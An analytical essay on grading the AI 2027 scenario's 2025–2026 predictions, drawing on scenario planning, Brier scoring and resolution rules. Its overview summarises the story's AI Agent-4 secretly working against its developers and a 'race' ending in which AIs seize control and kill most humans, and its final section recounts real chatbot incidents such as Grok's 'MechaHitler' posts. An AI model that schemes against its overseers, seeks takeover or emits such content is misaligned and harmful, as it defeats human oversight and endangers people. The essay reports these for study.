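# Judging the AI 2027 scenario by its first two years: late dates, correct order and what they imply for later milestones

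## The AI 2027 scenario and why its first two years are being graded

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, told as a story with dated chapters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and published it online on 3 April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, AI takes over the work of programmers, then that of AI researchers, and by December 2027 it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* calls this last stage artificial superintelligence (ASI).

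The AI 2027 chapters on 2025 and 2026 now describe the past, and several graders have published verdicts on them since February 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited this by stating that their goal was predictive accuracy and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Most readers, though, care more about whether to believe the chapters on 2027 than about early predictions such as an AI ordering a burrito in the summer of 2025. The first two years are only indirect evidence about 2027 because of how Kokotajlo and colleagues built the story.

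### What the scenario depicts

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever real company is ahead in AI. Its rivals trail it by three to nine months. Up to the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0 to Agent-4, and the story follows what each can do.

| Period | Main events | Figures in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents reach the public, bungle tasks and find few regular users; coding agents begin to change programming | 65% on OSWorld, 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
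| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest datacenters yet and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research | Capacity for a training run of 10^28 operations |
| Early 2026 | Coding automation: OpenBrain uses Agent-1 on its own research and releases it | Algorithmic progress 50% faster; 80% on OSWorld |
| Mid-2026 | China's leadership commits to the race and starts to nationalise AI research | China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power |
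| Late 2026 | A cheap Agent-1-mini appears; the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Stock market up 30% over the year; a protest of 10,000 people in Washington |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 trains almost without pause; China steals it in February | Algorithmic progress three times as fast |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 200,000 copies at work; progress four times as fast |
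| August to September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | Progress 25, then 50 times as fast |
| November to December 2027 | AI research becomes superintelligent, then AI in general | None |

OSWorld is a test of basic computer tasks, on which a typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%. SWE-bench Verified is a test of repairing real software. In the PDF edition of the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues put most of these exact scores in footnotes, while in the main text they describe agents more loosely as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice.

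The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, after staff at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, which the last row of the table follows, OpenBrain carries on, the AIs gradually come to run the economy and the state, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be on the human side. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wrote two endings because they wanted to know what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. Both endings share everything up to the vote, so the choice between them doesn't affect a grading of 2025 and 2026.

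The scenario's dates are approximate even in its authors' own accounts. The list of milestones puts the superhuman researcher in August 2027, but Agent-4 first appears in the September chapter. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, has superintelligence arriving "by early 2028", while the list has December 2027. A difference of a month or so between a prediction and an event therefore means little.

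### Milestones, uplift and time horizon

A milestone is a defined event or level of ability with a forecast date. The first major one in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all the cognitive work in AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human at AI research, follows in November 2027, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) in December. The takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts nine months in the scenario.

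The same authors' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a slightly weaker first milestone, the automated coder (AC). It defines AC as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. A company might make that choice while its best engineers still beat the AI at a few things, so AC can come before SC.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. The scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier" is the uplift on research into better algorithms. At 1.5, the value for early 2026, a company learns in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. It is also far smaller than the uplift on coding alone. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the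 equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer in March 2027, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithmic progress only quadruples because experiments still need time on scarce chips. A survey in which programmers report working twice as fast is therefore weak evidence of whether the research multiplier has reached 1.5.

The speed of the takeoff depends on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The authors guess that going from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take about three and a half years if only humans worked on the software. They then assume that uplift rises from 5 to 25 during this step, growing by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. This makes the work about ten times faster on average, which cuts the three and a half years to roughly four months.

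An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a one-hour horizon at 80% succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a person an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon on coding tasks had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2024 on. AI 2027 starts from a horizon of 30 minutes, gives the first doubling four months, and makes each later doubling 15% easier than the one before. It forecasts the superhuman coder at a horizon slightly above one year.

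A working year is about 2,000 hours, or twelve doublings of half an hour. If "15% easier" means that each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the twelve take 4 × (1 − 0.85^12) / 0.15 months. That is about 23 months, which runs from April 2025 to March 2027. With a fixed doubling time of four months, the twelve doublings take 48 months and end in 2029, and at the older pace of seven months they end in 2032. The date of the superhuman coder therefore depends heavily on the assumption that doublings keep getting faster.

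### How the authors wrote it

The team started from the present day, wrote what they thought would happen up to mid-2025, then wrote the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over, many times. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland told AXRP that the first draft dates from early 2024, that Dean supplied the forecasts of computing power and security, and that Alexander rewrote the whole scenario to make it readable. The website also has long technical supplements. The team used the computing forecasts more or less directly in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning after the story had taken shape, though the takeoff work did affect the spacing of the milestones.

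Lifland acknowledges that a scenario built strictly by choosing a likely next step each time comes out too normal. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely outcome for each month is that nothing wild happens, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. He thinks the team should probably have included more surprises.

The method also tends to make events in a story happen too early. Suppose a plan has four steps, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. A story that gives every step its most likely length lasts a year. The plan would take almost 23 months on average, and the chance that all four steps take three months each is about 6%. The average is longer because a step expected to take three months can run late by more than three months but can't finish more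 than three months early. The authors did not apply the rule mechanically, so the example shows only the direction of the error.

AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than the rest, partly because that period is nearer and partly because the forecast largely extends straight-line trends in spending on computing power, better algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the scenario depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research, and AI 2027 says events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

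Anyone who grades the scenario at the end of 2026 can check only the part that was least in dispute. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily and never to set off a takeoff could have written much of the chapter on 2025, with its better agents, larger datacenters and higher scores. Disagreement about the scenario centres on the events of 2027, which can't be graded yet.

That is truer of 2025 than of 2026. On the arithmetic above, the bending curve for time horizon has gone through about 2.5 doublings by the end of 2025 and the fixed four-month curve through 2.25, a gap too small to measure. By the end of 2026 the figures are about 9.5 and 5.25, and the horizons differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Some of the political and social events in the 2026 chapters, such as the nationalisation of Chinese AI research, also do not extrapolate any trend. These events and the 2026 time horizons are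 the risky predictions in the first two years.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 takes its title from the mode of its forecast, the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. The median, the date with even odds of earlier or later arrival, was further off. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

The most likely year and the median year differ when a forecast has a long tail on one side. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 22% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 39% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of that year is only 32%, and the running total does not pass 50% until early 2029. The forecaster can sincerely call 2027 the most likely year and still give two-to-one odds that the event will come later.

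AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists the team's earlier medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI about as capable as top human experts across cognitive work. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when drafting of AI 2027 began in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. For the superhuman coder, the scenario itself reports team medians from 2028 to 2030 and modes of 2027 or 2028. The team kept the scenario's earlier dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and because, as Alexander admitted, "it would be annoying to change."

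They disclosed some of this on the first day. A footnote on the front page gave a median for AGI somewhat later than the story's date and added, in the wording preserved in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, "This scenario depicts something like our mode." Alexander's post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review on the forum LessWrong, remarks that almost nobody connected with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as depicted.

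Most of the public did not read the footnotes. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario and that he now thought of AGI as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a retreat and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. On 22 November Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a paragraph to the front page saying that they did not know when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. Newspapers then compared the old mode with new medians as if the whole difference were a change of mind. The AI Futures Project called the comparison wrong, but conceded that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently".

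The objection that the clarification came late is fair about presentation. Readers notice a year in a title more than a footnote, and more than seven months passed before the front page explained it in plain view. But the authors did not invent the longer medians once the story began to slip, since the footnote and Alexander's post date from the launch. By Alexander's figure, the authors gave about four chances in five that reality would fall behind their story. They expected some delay, so a delay has to be large, or of an unexpected kind, before it counts much against them.

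### Three questions for a grader

Whether an event in the scenario happened, when it happened, and where it fell in the order of events are separate questions. Suppose a company builds a superhuman coder in March 2029 and a superhuman AI researcher five months later. Both events would be two years late, but their order and spacing would match the scenario exactly. Suppose instead that the coder arrives on time in March 2027 and that AI research is not automated for another decade. The first date would be correct, but the scenario's central claim, that automated coding leads quickly to automated research, would be wrong.

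A grader who marks each sentence true or false on its stated date would score the second of these worlds higher, because it has one hit and one miss while the first has two misses. But the first world is much more alarming for someone deciding how seriously to take the later chapters.

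## Whether a scenario can be scored as a forecast

Marking each sentence of AI 2027 true or false treats the scenario as a list of forecasts, but scenarios have mostly served another purpose. The planners who brought them into business wrote several conflicting stories at a time so that managers would think about all of them rather than bet on one. Researchers who measure forecasting skill ask for a probability, an exact question and a date, and a story rarely supplies all three. AI 2027 has elements of both traditions, so neither set of rules fits it completely.

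### Scenario planning at Shell

The US and French governments began using scenarios in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took them up in the late 1960s, and by 1981 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using them. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack described how the method developed at Shell, where he directed analysis of the business environment from 1971 to 1981.

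Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Conditions usually change little, so a forecast that extends the present usually does well, and managers come to rely on it. It then fails to predict the large shifts they most need to know about. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Wack recommended that managers stop looking for better forecasts and make uncertainty part of their planning.

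In September 1972 his team gave Shell's top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil-producing countries hold back supply and prices rise steeply in 1975, when an agreement on oil prices was due for renegotiation. In the B family, there is somehow enough oil. The team did not believe the B scenarios and wrote them to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. An earlier set had included a "surprise-free" scenario that matched what managers already expected. Wack thought that such scenarios rarely come true, but that managers would reject a set without one. It would therefore be a mistake to grade the B scenarios or the surprise-free one as failed predictions.

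The oil shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in the A scenarios. By then Shell's team had stopped relying on a date and had simulated a shock arriving before, during and after a business downturn. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the shock by five and fifteen years, so that Shell could estimate how much it would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come.

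Wack judged scenarios by whether they changed how managers saw the world. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on them, although the A family of scenarios turned out to be broadly right. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write more bluntly in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell ignored its early scenarios. People in the field still hold that prediction is not the purpose of scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) reported that planning in the Shell style "has never really been about predicting the future", and Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe the benefits of scenario planning in nearly the same terms in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

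Wack did not fully follow this in practice. He separated real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", meaning the coming consequences of events that have already happened. Heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, means that a flood will reach people downstream within days. By 1973 he counted the oil crisis as predetermined, so he was forecasting the event, though not its date. He also recalls that the events of that October convinced managers who had doubted the scenarios. If a success makes the method more credible, failures should count against it, but an account of one famous success doesn't show how many failures there were. Crediting Shell with predicting the event but not its timing also resembles a defence that Tetlock often heard from experts whose forecasts had failed.

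### The Brier score

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and political scientist, tested experts' predictions for almost twenty years and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Because the outcomes covered every possibility, the expert could not later choose a more convenient interpretation of the prediction.

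A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on a single occasion, so Tetlock needed a way of scoring many forecasts together. The usual measure is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For N yes-or-no questions, with p for each probability and o for each outcome, the average is

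Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions about AI:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reaches a set benchmark score by June | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A company opens a record datacenter by September | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A government takes over an AI laboratory by December | 30% | No | 0.09 |

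The score is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% to everything would get 0.25, and someone certain that all three events would happen would get 0.67.

Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. This is why AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.53 as the score for random guessing on one set of tournament questions. A score of 0.25 is therefore good on Brier's original version but poor on the version that counts only the error for "yes".

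Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

A story can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't assign probabilities to its events. It describes them all in the same tone, whether the writer was nearly certain or guessing. Lifland told AXRP that for the main points of AI 2027, the team tried to write what they thought most likely, but then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. His example was the goals the AIs end up with, which he thought the team had given a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

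A grader could handle the missing probabilities by treating every sentence as a 100% forecast. The score is then the share of claims that fail. This does little harm to claims the authors thought 90% likely, because the expected penalty is 0.10 instead of the 0.09 for a stated 90%. It is much less fair to a detail like the AIs' goals. If the true probability is 15%, the expected penalty is 0.85 when the claim is read as certain, but would be about 0.13 if the scenario could have stated the 15%.

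### Why a good story almost always fails somewhere

Adding detail to a story can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely to be right have only a 35% chance of all being right (0.9¹⁰). For thirty claims the chance is about 4%, and for fifty it is about 0.5%. AI 2027 contains dozens of claims about its first two years, many of them much less certain than 90%. Even excellent forecasters would almost certainly have got something wrong, so a single false sentence is very weak evidence about its authors' skill.

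The claims in a real story are not independent, which can greatly change the chance that all of them come true. Suppose ten claims all depend on whether companies keep spending on computing power. If they do, which has a 90% chance, all ten come true, and if they don't, none does. Each claim still has a 90% chance of being right, but the chance that all ten are right is 90%, instead of the 35% it would be if they were independent. The expected number of correct claims is nine in both cases. A grader can therefore compare the actual number of correct claims with the expected number without knowing how the claims depend on each other, but would need to know this to judge how surprising a perfect or very bad record would be.

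Wack used the arithmetic to challenge his own managers' planning. One of his B stories required three miracles at once, the first of which was exceptional luck in exploration. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. For three independent provinces, the chance would be 2.7%. Each discovery seemed possible to managers on its own, and they had been planning as though all of them would happen.

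People easily mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one. In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had been a politically active philosophy student. Most people rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off diplomatic relations. Their estimate was higher than that of a group asked only about the break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story feel more likely.

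AI 2027 is a chain of events throughout, and each event makes the next more believable. For example, China steals Agent-2, the theft intensifies the race, and the race makes OpenBrain reluctant to slow down. But each added event also lowers the probability that the whole scenario will happen.

### How imagining a future changes its apparent probability

Paul Schoemaker, a leading academic advocate of scenario planning, accepted that stories have this effect and argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that planners could use it. People usually give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate something like next year's profit margin, and vivid stories should widen those ranges by making extreme outcomes feel more likely. The paper reports two experiments on people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were consistent. According to Phadnis and colleagues' summary, MBA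 students did give wider ranges after working with scenarios. But in the notes to *Scenario Planning*, a 1995 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schoemaker adds that asking people to invent reasons for extreme outcomes can narrow their ranges, because they find their own reasons hard to believe.

Tetlock found that scenario exercises made his political experts' probabilities less coherent, according to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006). He had the experts think through the ways Canada might break up and the ways the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had split a vague possibility into particular stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces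 cling to Ontario and Alberta looks to the United States. They gave each plausible story a sizeable probability and lost track of the probabilities they had given the others.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, LeCompte adds that the inflation was worse for detailed stories and stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same, and worse for specialists than for well-informed amateurs. The experts most affected were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas, although they otherwise forecast best. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, tended to dismiss the strange possibilities and so avoided the error.

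Caplan also reports that the exercise made the experts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of things that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, which is a mistake whatever happens to Canada. Because Canada stayed whole, any exercise that led experts to take its break-up more seriously was bound to make them less accurate on that question. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

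Some defenders of scenarios reply that probability is the wrong measure. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2016) bases the method on the work of the economist George Shackle, who rated outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Several incompatible outcomes can all be unsurprising, so the ratings, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. This is a reasonable account of what Wack's managers were doing. It doesn't excuse Tetlock's experts, who were giving probabilities, and it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how likely AI 2027 was.

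Other experiments differ on whether scenarios make people more confident. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, in which psychology undergraduates predicted things like Chicago's murder rate decades ahead. Those who had used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts advising American transport agencies on real investments, such as ports and rail lines. Each expert gave a recommendation on each investment and a level of confidence in it, studied one scenario in depth, and then heard about the others. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgments had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence was almost unchanged, at 0.811 before and 0.814 after. The studies had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from a day of discussion.

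Their result for a single scenario is more relevant to AI 2027, which tells one story up to the autumn of 2027. After studying one story, experts became more favourable to investments that did well in it and less favourable to those that did badly. If AI 2027's readers react like the transport experts, they will shift their plans toward the events it describes, even if they don't become more confident overall. The scenario's authors may have been influenced in the same way during the more than a year they spent on the drafts. Kokotajlo nevertheless pushed his median date for AGI back by a year in that time, so writing the story did not visibly make his own forecast earlier.

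### AI 2027 as fiction and as forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues place *AI 2027* in both traditions. They aimed for predictive accuracy and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, which they admit means depicting "one of many possible futures". They call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play out a conflict over Taiwan, because describing a whole scenario makes people notice questions they had missed. Wack could have agreed with that reason, but he would have been less comfortable with a single timeline full of exact figures, since he wanted his presentations to have "less on figures and more on insight".

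Gary Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario* calls the scenario a work of fiction, not a forecast, and argues that the narrative techniques are "really carrying the weight". Marcus compares its effect to the Linda problem, in which people love a vivid, concrete story but are bad at estimating its probability. He also complains that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios and gives no probabilities for them. As an illustration of such an estimate, he supposes that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

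That figure depends on the probabilities Marcus assigns to the steps. Eight steps at 50% each give 0.4%, while eight at 80% give 17%. The steps are also far from independent, since a company with a superhuman coder is much more likely to get a superhuman researcher than a company without one. Even if a low figure for the exact story were right, it would prove little, because an equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls, with named products, share prices and protests, would also have a tiny chance of coming true in full. Most readers care about the chance of something broadly similar, which Marcus's multiplication doesn't estimate.

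His argument is stronger when he says that if useful AI researchers arrive late, everything that depends on them will be late too. He is also right that the story is more persuasive than the evidence for it. Lifland told AXRP that the team hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That is a good reason to write one, but it is also a reason for readers to be careful. LeCompte notes that people who cannot check a forecaster's record often judge a forecast by how detailed it is, and that more detailed forecasts may be less accurate.

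The charge that AI 2027 gives no probabilities is only partly fair. Its technical supplement contains forecasts for the superhuman coder, and Marcus praises it as thoughtful. He also uses it against the story, pointing out that only one of its three forecasts gave even a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. That fits the medians the authors gave at launch, and it shows they had published numbers a critic could use.

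The best reply to Marcus is in his own essay, where he disputes one of the scenario's dated claims. He quotes the passage in which OpenBrain's Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research by late 2025, and answers that the chance of reliable agents truly advancing AI research by the end of that year is small. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had written only that AI would soon transform research, neither side would have committed itself to anything by a date, and nobody could now check who was closer. Being checkable doesn't show that the story was likely, but it does distinguish it from most fiction, which isn't written to be checked against later events.

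### Attaching questions to a scenario

Several people have tried to combine scenario planning and forecasting. Schoemaker and Tetlock wrote *Superforecasting* (2016) together for Harvard Business Review. The fullest proposal is *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020, reprinted 2021) by J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock. In a passage quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they write that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasting gives too narrow a view.

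Their solution is to write several plausible futures and then forecast smaller events that would show which one is emerging. Slides on strategic foresight from the Treasurers Roundtable (2021) call such events signposts and group the questions about them into clusters. Every question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Forecasters put a probability on each question and revise it as news comes in. Policymakers tracking these futures then have "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge", according to a passage from the article quoted in Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball*. The signposts work only if the answers to the questions would differ between the futures.

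CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this with a pilot project called Foretell, in which a crowd of forecasters gave probabilities for near-term questions about technology and security. Its report quotes a warning from Scoblic, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that making a question precise enough to resolve "precludes asking 'big' questions". AI 2027 shows the difficulty well. Some passages convert easily into questions and others hardly convert at all:

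| Passage in the scenario | Question a forecaster could answer | What the question misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score 80% on OSWorld in early 2026 | Will any AI have a published OSWorld score of at least 80% by 30 April 2026? | Whether agents are useful at work |
| 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026 | Will a major newspaper report an anti-AI protest of at least 10,000 people there by 31 December 2026? | How the wider public feels |
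| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 | Will a leading company publish a measured speed-up of at least 1.5 by 30 April 2026? | The speed-up itself, if no company measures or publishes it |

The last row matters most to the scenario's argument, but its question is the worst in the table. A "no" could mean that AI was not speeding up research, or that it was and the companies had not said so.

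Questions like these would have been most useful if they had been written in April 2025, with the authors' probabilities attached. A grader who writes them in 2026 can still decide whether each event happened, but nobody can recover how likely the authors thought it was. Any probability the authors supplied now would be influenced by what they have seen since. Without the original probabilities, the individual claims can be graded as right or wrong, early or late, but they can't be given a Brier score.

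Alexander gave a 20% chance that events overall would move at least as fast as in the scenario. His squared-error penalty is 0.2², or 0.04, if they move more slowly, and 0.8², or 0.64, if they keep pace. A delay would therefore make his forecast look good, but a sceptic who had given the same pace a 1% chance would do even better, with a penalty of 0.0001. We would need many more forecasts of the same kind to tell whether his 20% was well judged or lucky.

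## Strict and charitable readings of vague predictions

Grading a prediction in AI 2027 requires a resolution rule, which sets out what has to happen for the prediction to count as true. Strict resolution goes by the literal words and the stated date, while charitable resolution goes by what the writer evidently meant. The choice of rule can matter as much as the evidence. One independent tracker lists 53 predictions from the scenario, and a reader can get a success rate of 26%, 51%, 61% or 87% from the same list.

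To arrive at any such figure, a grader has to extract a claim from the prose, choose a measure, set a deadline, pick a judge and assign a grade. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in February 2026 for their own chapters on 2025, and concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. They also commented on the story passage by passage, so readers can see where a different decision would have changed the verdict.

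### What counts as one prediction

In the scenario's chapter on mid-2025, coding agents are "taking instructions via Slack or Teams and making substantial code changes on their own", which sometimes saves hours or even days. The passage contains at least three claims, about the use of office chat programs (Slack and Teams), the agents' independence and the time saved. AI Futures Project didn't think agents were used especially heavily in Slack or Teams, but credited the prediction in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously. A grader who scores the three claims separately might award two out of three, while one who requires every detail awards nothing and one who goes by the gist gives full marks.

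The passage also leaves open how many agents behave this way. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, sometimes Y, or Y at least once. A single agent taking instructions in Slack would satisfy the weakest reading, so a literal reading isn't always the stricter one.

Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, studied the many predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half marks for predicting that most local roads would not change. Splitting a passage can also be too harsh, because if three statements depend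 on a fourth, one mistake produces four misses. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009, while Armstrong's list has 172.

Some claims are already true when a forecast is made. AI 2027 describes OpenBrain training its model to follow a written document of goals and rules. Real companies were already doing this in April 2025, and AI Futures Project admits that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, because they were judging accuracy, not difficulty. That is fair when judging whether one statement is true, but forecasters can raise their success rate as much as they like by adding trivial ones.

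A grader must also decide which real companies and models the fictional names stand for. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), a prediction market on the scenario's claims, defined OpenBrain as the leading American AI company at the time. Its creator later added that AI revenue would decide the leader if a candidate belonged to a larger corporation. Ranking companies by model quality could give a different answer. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading doubted that any company was in the lead, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

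Another commenter raised the same problem about Agent-1. The commenter read the project's graph as showing that Agent-1 can do tasks that take a person between a week and a month. No company had such a model yet, so the commenter asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. The grading had compared the story with the best real models of late 2025. That seems right for a dated claim, but it means that "Agent-1 is a good hacker" can be counted as correct even if no model matches Agent-1's other abilities.

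Sometimes a grader attributes a claim to the scenario that isn't in it. The blog Second Thoughts reported that Kokotajlo, an AI 2027 co-author, had admitted AI propaganda was less effective than feared. Kokotajlo replied that he had been talking about *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, and that AI 2027 didn't really depict AI propaganda by mid-2026. The blog's author then added corrections to the post.

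### "Frequently" and "no longer any"

According to the chapter on late 2025, "finishes training" has become a misnomer because companies frequently update their models with new data or partially retrain them to fix weaknesses. The AI Futures Project judged this correct, citing a common guess among outsiders that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are continuations of the same base model. It added that companies were releasing models more often.

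One commenter gave the prediction only "a B- to B" because AI 2027 never defined "frequently". The commenter had imagined daily or weekly retraining that would keep a model up to date with the news, but still felt that people were waiting for the next Claude model to finish training. The commenter also noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, which is frequent compared with once a year but not with once a day.

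Kokotajlo replied that continual learning arrives in early 2027 in the story, so readers shouldn't take AI 2027 to have predicted it for 2025. The text supports him, because the later description of Agent-2 as a model that never really stops training would add nothing if models already learned every day in 2025. Nearby passages can rule out a reading in this way, but they don't define "frequently". The evidence for the authors' own verdict is also thin, since the companies haven't confirmed the guess about the shared base model.

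The hardest case is a claim about chatbots behaving badly. AI 2027 says that by late 2025 there are "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" in real use. Its examples are Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

AI Futures Project calls MechaHitler a potential counterexample and accepts that it was as extreme as the earlier incidents. But the scenario had limited the prediction in a footnote. According to the footnote, the earlier incidents were interesting because users did not seem to have prompted or encouraged them, and in 2025 people would still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things if they tried. AI Futures Project considered MechaHitler a mixture of user prompting and autonomous behaviour, and left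 unclear how far it should count as a counterexample.

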